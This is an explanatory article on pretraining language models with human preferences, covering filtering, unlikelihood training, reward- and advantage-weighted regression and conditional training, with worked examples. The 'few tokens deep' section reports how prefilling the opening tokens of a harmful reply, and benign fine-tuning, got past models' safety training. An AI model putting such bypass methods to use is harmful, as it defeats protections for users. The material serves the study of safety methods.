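# Pretraining language models with human preferences: methods and results

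## How language models are pretrained and then corrected

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it learns to do from very large collections of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers usually train it in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict text of every kind, including text that people would not want it to produce. In post-training, developers turn the model into a usable assistant and try to correct unwanted behaviour it learned in pretraining. Pretraining with human preferences is a group of methods that move part of this correction into the first stage, so that judgements about falsehoods, insults, leaked personal details and other unwanted output shape the model from the beginning.

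### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Researchers call this objective maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). In slightly simplified notation, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write it for a document $x$ of $T$ tokens as

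$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize this sum over all documents.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the number is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 after the first four words, it contributes log 0.001, or about −6.9, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it contributes about −0.1. Training pushes the probability up, and a model that reaches 0.9 will complete the phrase with somebody's number.

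The pretraining objective has no term for whether a sentence is true, civil or private. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists the usual results as offensive language, breaches of privacy, falsehoods, and social bias that reflects who writes most on the internet. Getting better at the objective does not fix these problems, because a good imitator that is given sloppy code will continue with sloppy code, even if the user wanted something better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Memorisation also gets worse with scale. Carlini and colleagues found that the larger models in one family memorised two to five times as much as the smaller ones.

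### The standard correction

Pretraining alone produces a base model. Correction normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset of prompts with good answers. The objective is still MLE, and only the text changes. Korbak notes that only about 1,000 examples can be enough for competitive results, but somebody has to write or select the answers.

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and the next step exploits this. The model produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a human labeller picks the better. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$, to predict those choices. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, is

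$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means that labellers should prefer the first answer about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty:

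$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce the single top-scoring text over and over. The model could also drift into kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same goal but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

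An early trial of RLHF on language models shows that the method can work with little data but depends on the quality of human judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations. Training on 5,000 such choices changed a model's style enough that people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 choices, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of the four-way choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

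### Slow to forget

All this work starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted text. Korbak and colleagues gave that as a reason to intervene sooner, arguing that large models are resistant to forgetting their training data and become more so as their size increases.

The studies they cite support this only indirectly. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on one task and then on another. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. But these were image classifiers, and Ramasesh and colleagues call their work on language models preliminary. Carlini and colleagues measured how much text a model can recite after pretraining, not how much of it survives fine-tuning.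 Neither study tested whether fine-tuning removes a model's tendency to insult people.

Later results are mixed on whether larger language models forget less, so size alone is a weak reason to start training on human preferences early. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining and that larger ones kept more. *RL's Razor* (2025), however, reports that the tradeoff between old and new skills in supervised fine-tuning was the same at every size tested, and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent link between size and forgetting for most capabilities. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In one family of models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats (the unit of the logarithms above) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But with a fixed amount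 of fine-tuning text, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and the large models also forgot when fine-tuned on more text.

A better argument rests on the quantity of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a model as a device that compresses two datasets at once, a huge one from pretraining and a small one from post-training. They then ask what happens when a little new data disturbs it. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the large and the small dataset, let $k$ be the ratio of their sizes, and let $l$ be the amount of new data relative to the small set. Their theorem is

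$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the post-training set, the fit to the post-training data worsens about a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. This tendency to spring back toward pretraining is called elasticity. It would also explain why models can resist changes to their pretrained behavior yet lose their safety training more easily, two complaints that otherwise seem to conflict.

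Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster in the second stage. The effect was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models pretrained on more text. The theorem assumes a particular distribution of the data, and because of the cost, they could not follow the effect through all of pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts Ji and colleagues' explanation and adds that the reversion comes mainly from fine-tuning examples that the aligned model predicts badly. If so, selecting later data carefully could prevent some of it.

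### A few tokens deep

The other complaint is that post-training may change little more than how a reply opens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their post-trained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The paper also tested models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies, to measure their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with.

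Two further tests show how much the opening words of a reply affect the rest of it. The base model Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. They then gave the post-trained chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The researchers attribute this to how the model was trained. People who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway. And in RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that the reward model would give a low score.

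A thin layer of this kind might also wear off by accident during benign fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on harmless data, as when a company adapts a model to its own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on ordinary instruction datasets, and the 2024 study repeated the exercise with dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics.

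| Study | Model | Harmless data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum (summaries) | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL Create Context (queries) | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8k (mathematics) | 1.5% | 3.3% |
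| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Samsum (summaries) | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The damage varies with the model, the data and the training settings. Mathematics data did little harm to Llama, and none of the three datasets in the 2024 study changed Gemma's rate by much more than a percentage point. In the 2023 study, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data limited GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20–22%, still far above where it began. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

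Post-training need not be shallow. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful reply fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. In a separate experiment, they penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, which kept the attack success rate at 3.2% after training on the Samsum summarisation dataset, with almost no loss in summary quality. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged order of training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that the gain held between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply.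 The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the reply had run. Post-trained models thus already carry information about harm that does not affect their output. Intervention during pretraining has to outperform these improved methods as well as standard post-training.

### Where a preference can enter pretraining

Both lines of criticism lead their authors to mention pretraining data, without much enthusiasm. Ji and colleagues consider cleaning the data effective but not cost-effective, and the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues warns that a model can still generalise its way to harmful behaviour that it rarely saw. Cleaning is only one option, however. Developers can express a preference through:

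- the text they keep, by dropping documents that score badly;
- the weight each passage carries in the MLE sum, which they can shrink or turn into a penalty;
- the labels they attach, so that the model learns good and bad text as different things;
- the wording, if they rewrite harmful passages before training;
- the text they add, such as refusals or documents about how an AI system should behave;
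- the reward for the model's own output, if it writes continuations during pretraining and something grades them.

A classifier, a set of rules or another model usually scores how acceptable each piece of text is, because people can't read and grade billions of sentences. In the 2023 experiments of Korbak and colleagues, the "human preferences" of the title came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style. Korbak acknowledges that the phrase means the preferences of system designers.

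The scorer determines what the model can learn from it. Detoxify is designed to detect rude and disrespectful comments. When Qi and colleagues ran it on 100 explicitly harmful instructions and 100 harmful answers, it flagged 6 of the instructions and 27 of the answers. GPT-4, applying a written usage policy, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. A model pretrained to score well on Detoxify might become very polite and still explain how to commit fraud.

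## Dropping, penalising or reweighting text that scores badly

Korbak and colleagues divided every document into segments and graded each one, because a single grade would hide one insult or private phone number in an otherwise harmless page. They then compared several ways to use the grades in pretraining. Filtering drops documents with poor grades. Unlikelihood training penalises the model for predicting a bad segment. Reward-weighted regression and its variant, advantage-weighted regression, let the model learn from bad segments but usually give them less weight.

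### Scoring each segment

A document is a sequence of segments $x=(x^1,\dots,x^{|x|})$, where $|x|$ is the number of segments. A segment is a sentence in ordinary prose and a line in computer code. The scorer gives each segment a reward $R(x^i)$, with higher rewards for better text. In the 2023 experiments, the best possible reward was 0, and anything objectionable made it negative. Thresholds are easier to follow with the sign reversed, so this section uses the badness score $s(x^i)=-R(x^i)$.

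The researchers scored about 3.32 billion tokens for each of three tasks. For toxicity and personal information they took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. For code style they took 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. The language models were small, with 124 million parameters.

The researchers scored toxicity with Detoxify, a set of classifiers from the company Unitary. Its training data came from three Jigsaw competitions in recognising toxic comments (Hanu, *unbiased toxic roberta*). Because these comments were short, the researchers split documents into sentences before scoring them. A sentence's badness score is the probability that it is toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

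Scrubadub, a detector of personal information, uses fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and a small language-processing model to find the names of people, places and organisations. The badness score is the number of detections per character. It covers much more than private information. For example, "Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812." contains two names in 32 characters and would score about 0.06, although it exposes nobody. In *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub*, rasikabh also warns that the labels may be inaccurate and that some personal information may have escaped detection.

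The third scorer, pycodestyle, checks code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, and counts violations per character. The line `x,y=5,6` lacks a space after each comma and spaces around the equals sign, so it has three violations in seven characters, a score of about 0.43. A program can pass this test and still compute the wrong answer. Whether a line violates the guide can also depend on the lines before it.

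Scoring adds to the compute needed for pretraining, and Detoxify had as many parameters as the language models in these experiments, but a larger language model doesn't necessarily need a larger scorer. Korbak and colleagues also note that developers can score a dataset once and reuse the scores in every later training run, whereas RLHF needs new scores for the text that each new model generates.

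Filtering and unlikelihood training need a threshold $t$ that separates acceptable from unacceptable text. The researchers compared several values by how badly the model's own samples scored and how far its predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. They chose the following thresholds, which are badness scores.

| Task | Filtering: highest document average | Unlikelihood: highest segment score |
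|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.00078 | 0.00078 |
| Personal information | 0.000286 | 0 |
| Python style | 0.00236 | 0 |

The toxicity thresholds are very strict, so much of the text that counts as bad is harmless. In unlikelihood training, even a sentence with a 0.1% probability of being toxic counts as bad. Conditional training, which labels segments as good or bad, used a lower threshold of 0.056%, and Korbak and colleagues reported that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good label.

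A short forum post reads, "The library opens at nine. Only an idiot would ask that. The café is next door." Suppose Detoxify scores the insult 0.95 and each of the other sentences 0.0005. These scores and the token probabilities in the rest of the example are illustrative, but the thresholds and other settings come from the toxicity experiments.

### Filtering whole documents

Filtering is the simplest of the four methods and the closest to what developers already do when they clean a dataset. Korbak and colleagues trace it to earlier work such as Solaiman and Dennison's 2021 paper on adapting language models with curated data. In terms of badness scores, the objective is

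$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \bar{s}(x)\le t\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\quad \bar{s}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}s(x^i)$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ is the ordinary MLE objective, and $\bar{s}(x)$ is the average badness of the document's segments. A document that fails the filter contributes nothing, so in practice the researchers removed it before training. In the released code (tomekkorbak, 2023, *pretraining-with-human-feedback*), filtering and MLE use the same loss function and differ only in a dataset setting.

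The forum post has an average score of (0.0005 + 0.95 + 0.0005) / 3, or about 0.317, roughly 400 times the threshold of 0.00078. Filtering therefore removes the whole post from the training data, including the harmless sentences about the library and the café. The post would need about 3,400 sentences as clean as the one about the library to bring its average below the threshold.

Averaging can also let bad text through. A document of 100 sentences might contain a single email address, in a sentence 50 characters long. That sentence scores 1/50, or 0.02, so the document averages 0.0002, which is below the threshold of 0.000286 for personal information. The document stays in the training set, and the model learns from the email address exactly as it would under MLE. In a document of ten sentences, the same address would raise the average to 0.002, and the filter would remove the document.

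The main drawback of filtering is that it discards data. Korbak and colleagues said that they kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and went through them about four times to reach the full number of training tokens. (The released models are labelled "Filtering median", which suggests a cut at the halfway point and about two passes.) Repeating documents adds no new facts, words or styles. It also gives the model more chances to memorise what remains, which is a problem if the filter is meant to protect personal information and has missed some.

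The paper cites two further objections to filtering from earlier research: less varied training data can make a model less robust, and filtering for toxicity can amplify social biases. In the 2023 comparison, filtering was still a strong baseline for reducing unwanted output, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

### Penalising bad segments

Unlikelihood training keeps the whole document and tries to teach the model what not to write. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. The version for pretraining is

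$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,s(x^i)\le t}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i:\,s(x^i)>t}\;\sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|}\log\!\big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\big)$$

The first sum covers acceptable segments and is ordinary MLE, with $x^{<i}$ denoting all earlier segments. The second sum covers bad segments, where $|x^i|$ is the number of tokens in segment $i$, $x^i_j$ is its $j$-th token, and $x^i_{<j}$ denotes the tokens before that one. If the model gives $x^i_j$ a probability $p$, then $1-p$ is the combined probability of every other token in the vocabulary. Training raises $1-p$ and so lowers $p$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

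The penalty grows with the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the token. At $p=0.9$, $\log(1-p)$ is about −2.3, and at $p=0.001$ it is about −0.001. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives each token a raw score. MLE raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. Unlikelihood training lowers a bad token's raw score in proportion to $p$, so its effect fades as the token becomes improbable. Reversing the sign of MLE would not have this property, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and training would keep lowering the token's score long after its probability had become negligible.

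In the forum post, the sentences about the library and the café pass the threshold and count as usual. The insult fails. Treating each word as one token and ignoring the full stop, its terms might look like this:

| Token | Probability $p$ | MLE term $\log p$ | Unlikelihood term $\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| an | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| idiot | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
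| would | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| ask | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| that | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Well over half of the penalty falls on "would", and only about 7% on "idiot". The formula penalises every token in a bad sentence, but it gives the largest penalties to the most predictable tokens, which are often small grammatical words. The model learned to predict "would" in such a position largely from inoffensive text, so the penalty works against what it has learned about ordinary grammar.

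The strict threshold makes this worse. The toxicity experiments used $t=0.00078$ and $\alpha=1$, which penalises the model for the predictable words in many inoffensive sentences. This may be why unlikelihood training made the model far less toxic but also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. The Python style experiments used $\alpha=0.01$, which makes the penalty a hundred times weaker.

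The unlikelihood term also doesn't specify what should replace the bad token, whereas MLE raises the probability of one particular word. The unlikelihood loss is the same whether the probability taken from "idiot" goes to "expert", "fool" or a word that makes no sense, so the model has to learn which of these to prefer from acceptable segments.

### Giving bad segments less weight

A gentler approach is to let the model imitate everything, but to imitate bad text less. The idea comes from reinforcement learning. Peters and Schaal proposed reward-weighted regression (RWR) in 2007 for controlling robots. Researchers later found a wider use for this kind of method in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recordings of good and bad behaviour, each with a reward attached. A scored collection of text has much the same structure. For a language model, the objective is

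$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\exp\!\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

Each segment's MLE term is multiplied by a weight, $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$. A reward of 0 gives a weight of 1, and lower rewards give smaller weights, with the constant $\beta$ controlling how quickly the weight falls. All weights approach 1 when $\beta$ is very large, and RWR becomes plain MLE. If $\beta$ is very small, bad segments have almost no weight, which is close to deleting them while leaving the rest of the document in place.

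For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used $\beta=1$. The sentence about the library then has a weight of $e^{-0.0005}$, or 0.9995, and the insult has a weight of $e^{-0.95}$, or 0.39. In the table above, the log-probabilities of the insult's tokens add up to −13.9, and RWR multiplies this by the weight to give −5.4. Training still raises the probability of every token in the insult, including "idiot", but less strongly.

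The published settings leave little room for a larger effect. The last column below follows directly from the formula.

| Task | $\beta$ | Example of a bad segment | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 | The worst possible sentence | −1 | 0.37 |
| Personal information | 10 | One detection in 50 characters | −0.02 | 0.998 |
| Personal information | 10 | One detection for every character | −1 | 0.90 |
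| Python style | 10 | The line `x,y=5,6` | −0.43 | 0.96 |

For personal information, the weights are so close to 1 that RWR is nearly the same as MLE. Even a detection for every character, which is impossible, would reduce a segment's weight by only about 10%. This assumes that the rewards enter the formula unscaled. The documentation by tomekkorbak describes no rescaling, and the full configuration of *gifted_hugle*, the model trained with RWR on personal information, has $\beta=10$ and no scaling factor. The scores are less certain, because rasikabh describes them as the percentage of words that Scrubadub flags, not detections per character. If that means a fraction between 0 and 1, the lowest possible weight is again 0.90.

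How much would such weights change what the model writes? A model that fits the weighted objective perfectly gives each possible next segment a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{data}}(x^i\mid x^{<i})\,\exp\!\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is how often that segment follows the earlier ones in the training text. (The ideal solution of the RLHF objective has the same form, with the starting model in place of the training text.) Suppose that 10% of the replies to some question are insults with a reward of −0.95, and that the rest are clean. Under MLE the model would learn to insult people 10% of the time. Under RWR with $\beta=1$, the share falls to about 4%. With $\beta=0.1$ it would fall below one in 100,000.

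For personal information, with a reward of −0.02 and $\beta=10$, a 10% share would fall only to 9.98%. RWR can greatly reduce unwanted output in principle, but not at these settings, and it had little effect in the 2023 comparison.

### Comparing each segment with what the model expected

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a refinement of RWR. It judges a segment by whether it turned out better or worse than its beginning suggested. The objective is

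$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|}\exp\!\big(A(x^i_j)/\beta\big)\log \pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|}\big[V_\theta(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big]^2$$

$$A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V_\theta(x^i_j)$$

$V_\theta(x^i_j)$ is the value estimate, the model's prediction at token $j$ of the reward for the whole segment. It is produced by a small extra layer on top of the language model, and the two share all their other parameters. The advantage, $A$, is the actual reward minus this estimate. The first part of the objective is MLE with a separate weight for each token, and the second trains the value estimate by penalising its squared error. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts, and $\beta$ has the same role as in RWR.

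For the same insult with $\beta=1$, the model might predict a reward of −0.05 at "Only", when there is little sign of an insult. The advantage is −0.95 + 0.05, or −0.90, which gives the token a weight of 0.41. At "would", the context already includes "idiot", and the model might predict −0.90. The advantage is now only −0.05, and the weight rises to 0.95. Because the prediction has become accurate, the rest of the insult counts almost as much as ordinary text.

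In a clean sentence, the weight can instead rise above 1. After "You are such a", the forecast might be −0.40. If the next word is "help" and the sentence gets a reward of −0.001, the advantage is about 0.40 and the weight is 1.49. AWR therefore gives extra weight to harmless endings of sentences that began badly, which RWR cannot do. In most of the library sentence, forecast and reward are both close to zero, so the weight is close to 1 and AWR has nearly the same effect as MLE.

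For toxicity the researchers used $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. For personal information they used $\beta=0.1$, compared with 10 in RWR. With this setting, a sentence with a reward of −0.02 has a weight of about 0.82 if the model predicted a reward of 0. The model therefore still learns to reproduce the personal details in the sentence, though less strongly. AWR and RWR performed similarly. Both avoided unwanted text only slightly better than MLE, and both lost a significant amount of general ability.

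Most of the weights are close to 1, so they alone do not explain that loss. In AWR, the extra forecasting task takes up parameters that the model also needs for language. Training settings may have contributed too. In the toxicity experiments, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024 sequences, while MLE and the other methods used 64. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the RWR and AWR models received a sixteenth as many parameter updates. But the researchers tuned the batch size separately for each method, and used 64 for every method in the personal information experiments, so batch size could explain at most part of the result.

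## Conditional training: labelling text as good or bad

Filtering, penalties and lower weights limit how much a model learns from bad text. Conditional training lets the model learn from all the text at full weight, but puts a label in front of each segment marking it as good or bad. The model learns which kind of text follows each label, and the developer then prompts it with the "good" label. In the 2023 comparison, this method gave the best balance between clean output and general ability, and several later projects build on it.

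### Labelling each segment

The method adds two control tokens to the vocabulary, one for good text and one for bad. The scorer grades every sentence or line, and a threshold decides which token goes in front of it. For personal information and Python style, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so a single detection or violation made a segment bad. With their toxicity threshold of 0.00056, the forum post from the previous section would enter training like this:

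| Control token | Sentence that follows it | Badness score |
|---|---|---|
| good | The library opens at nine. | 0.0005 |
| bad | Only an idiot would ask that. | 0.95 |
| good | The café is next door. | 0.0005 |

Training is ordinary MLE on the labelled text. If $c^i$ is the control token in front of segment $x^i$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i\mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big]$$

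The first term trains the model to predict the label from the text so far. Later methods use this ability to make a model flag unsafe text as it writes. The second term trains the model to write a segment that fits its label.

Earlier researchers had usually put one control code at the top of a document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual segments worked substantially better. A single label on the forum post would mark either the café sentence as bad or the insult as good.

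They also left a random 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved general ability and had a negligible effect on unwanted output. Their explanation is that ordinary text has no control tokens between sentences, so it differs from the training data if every training sentence is labelled.

### Generating with the good token

To generate text, the developer supplies the good token and lets the model continue. But the model has also learned to predict control tokens, so without intervention it would normally produce another one at the end of its first sentence. Only about 5% of sentences had the good label in the toxicity experiments, so the new token would usually be the bad one, and the next sentence would match it.

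Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of the bad token to zero. For toxicity and personal information, they also blocked the good token, so each sample of up to 128 tokens was conditioned on a single good token at the start. For Python, they let the model generate a good token before each line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

In the tests on hostile prompts, the good token went before the prompt, which in effect labels the user's words as good, whatever they are. Insults hardly ever come straight after a good token in the training data, so these prompts are a hard test of the method.

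### What the model learns

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would follow after the good token. Korbak writes it as

$$p(x\mid \text{good})=\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{good})}\;\propto\;p(\text{good}\mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often a continuation occurs in the training text, and $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is the chance that it gets the good label. The denominator $p(\text{good})$, the overall share of good labels, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

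Suppose a sentence begins "The new manager is" and has four possible continuations. The numbers are illustrative. The label depends on the whole sentence, so $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, "late" might become "late today" or "late again, the lazy fool".

| Continuation | $p(x)$ | $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ | Product | After the good token | After the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
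| friendly | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 68% | 9% |
| late | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 28% | 32% |
| useless | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4% | 38% |
| an idiot | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 21% |

The products add up to 0.53, which is $p(\text{good})$, and dividing each product by 0.53 gives the column for the good token. A model trained with plain MLE would call the manager an idiot 10% of the time. The insult disappears when the model is conditioned on the good token and becomes roughly twice as likely when it is conditioned on the bad token.

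Korbak shows that the ideal result of RLHF with $\beta=1$ fits the same formula if $p(x)$ comes from the starting model and $p(\text{good}\mid x)$ is $\exp(r(x))$, where the reward $r$ is never positive. Conditional training as tested in 2023 was cruder because the scorer only marked each finished sentence as passing or failing. The ideal good mode therefore produces only the sentences that passed, in their original proportions. If 5% of sentences pass, each of them becomes 20 times as likely as before, and all other sentences get zero probability, including many harmless ones.

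A label also relieves the model of guesswork. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe what an unlabelled model has to do when the training text mixes several kinds of writing. With $k$ for the kind, its prediction is

$$\sum_{k} p(k\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid k,\,x_{<t})$$

The model infers the kind of text, $k$, from the context with probability $p(k\mid x_{<t})$, and continues accordingly. Whoever writes the context therefore controls this inference, and a few sentences in the style of a Reddit thread may be enough to produce more of the same. A label gives the model $k$ directly, so the model doesn't need to infer it from the style of the text.

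### The same target as filtering, with more to learn from

Filtering sentence by sentence with the same threshold would have the same ideal result, because only the sentences that passed would remain. The filter in the 2023 paper judged whole documents, so its target was similar but not identical. A conditionally trained model trains on the whole dataset once, whereas keeping only the safest 5% of 3.32 billion tokens leaves very roughly 170 million, which a model would have to go through about 20 times to train on the same amount of text.

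The model uses the same parameters after either token, so the grammar, word meanings and facts it learns from sentences labelled bad remain available after the good token. For example, if a harmless sentence about a museum's opening just misses the threshold, the model still learns the opening date and can state it in a new sentence after the good token.

The model also learns how to continue with good text after bad text. In the forum post, a civil sentence about the café comes straight after an insult. A strictly filtered dataset has few such examples, but an assistant with rude users needs to learn from them. This fits the finding that conditional training mostly preserved the general ability of models trained with MLE, while filtering often reduced it.

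### From control codes to rewards

Researchers were conditioning text generation on labels well before anyone used the labels for human preferences. Ficler and Goldberg generated text with chosen attributes in 2017. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale in CTRL, a language model whose control codes came from the structure of the data, such as a page's web address or a post's subreddit. Conditional training uses the same mechanism, but its labels mark text as good or bad instead of describing where it came from.

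Conditional training also has precedents in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning methods usually predict how much reward each action will bring and then choose the best one. In 2019 Schmidhuber proposed instead making the desired reward an input and the action the output. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this principle to recorded sequences of rewards, states and actions. When the developer specifies a high reward, the model produces the kind of action that went with high rewards in the recordings. Korbak and colleagues point out that their method has the same structure, with a sentence as the action and the good token as the high reward.

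### Labelling only part of the data

In the same month as the 2023 comparison, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA published *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, which used labels in plain English. They cut their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and a matching sentence for toxic text in front of 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About 65% of all samples had no label.

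The researchers then measured how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at the same prompt. With the non-toxic sentence in front of the prompt, this happened about 61% less often than with an ordinary model, averaged over four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced the rate by 17%, but the filter was mild and replaced only the 4% of samples that scored 0.5 or more. Most of the benefit of labelling came from using the label at generation, which made a difference of 54 percentage points, so training on labelled data did little if the user left the label out.

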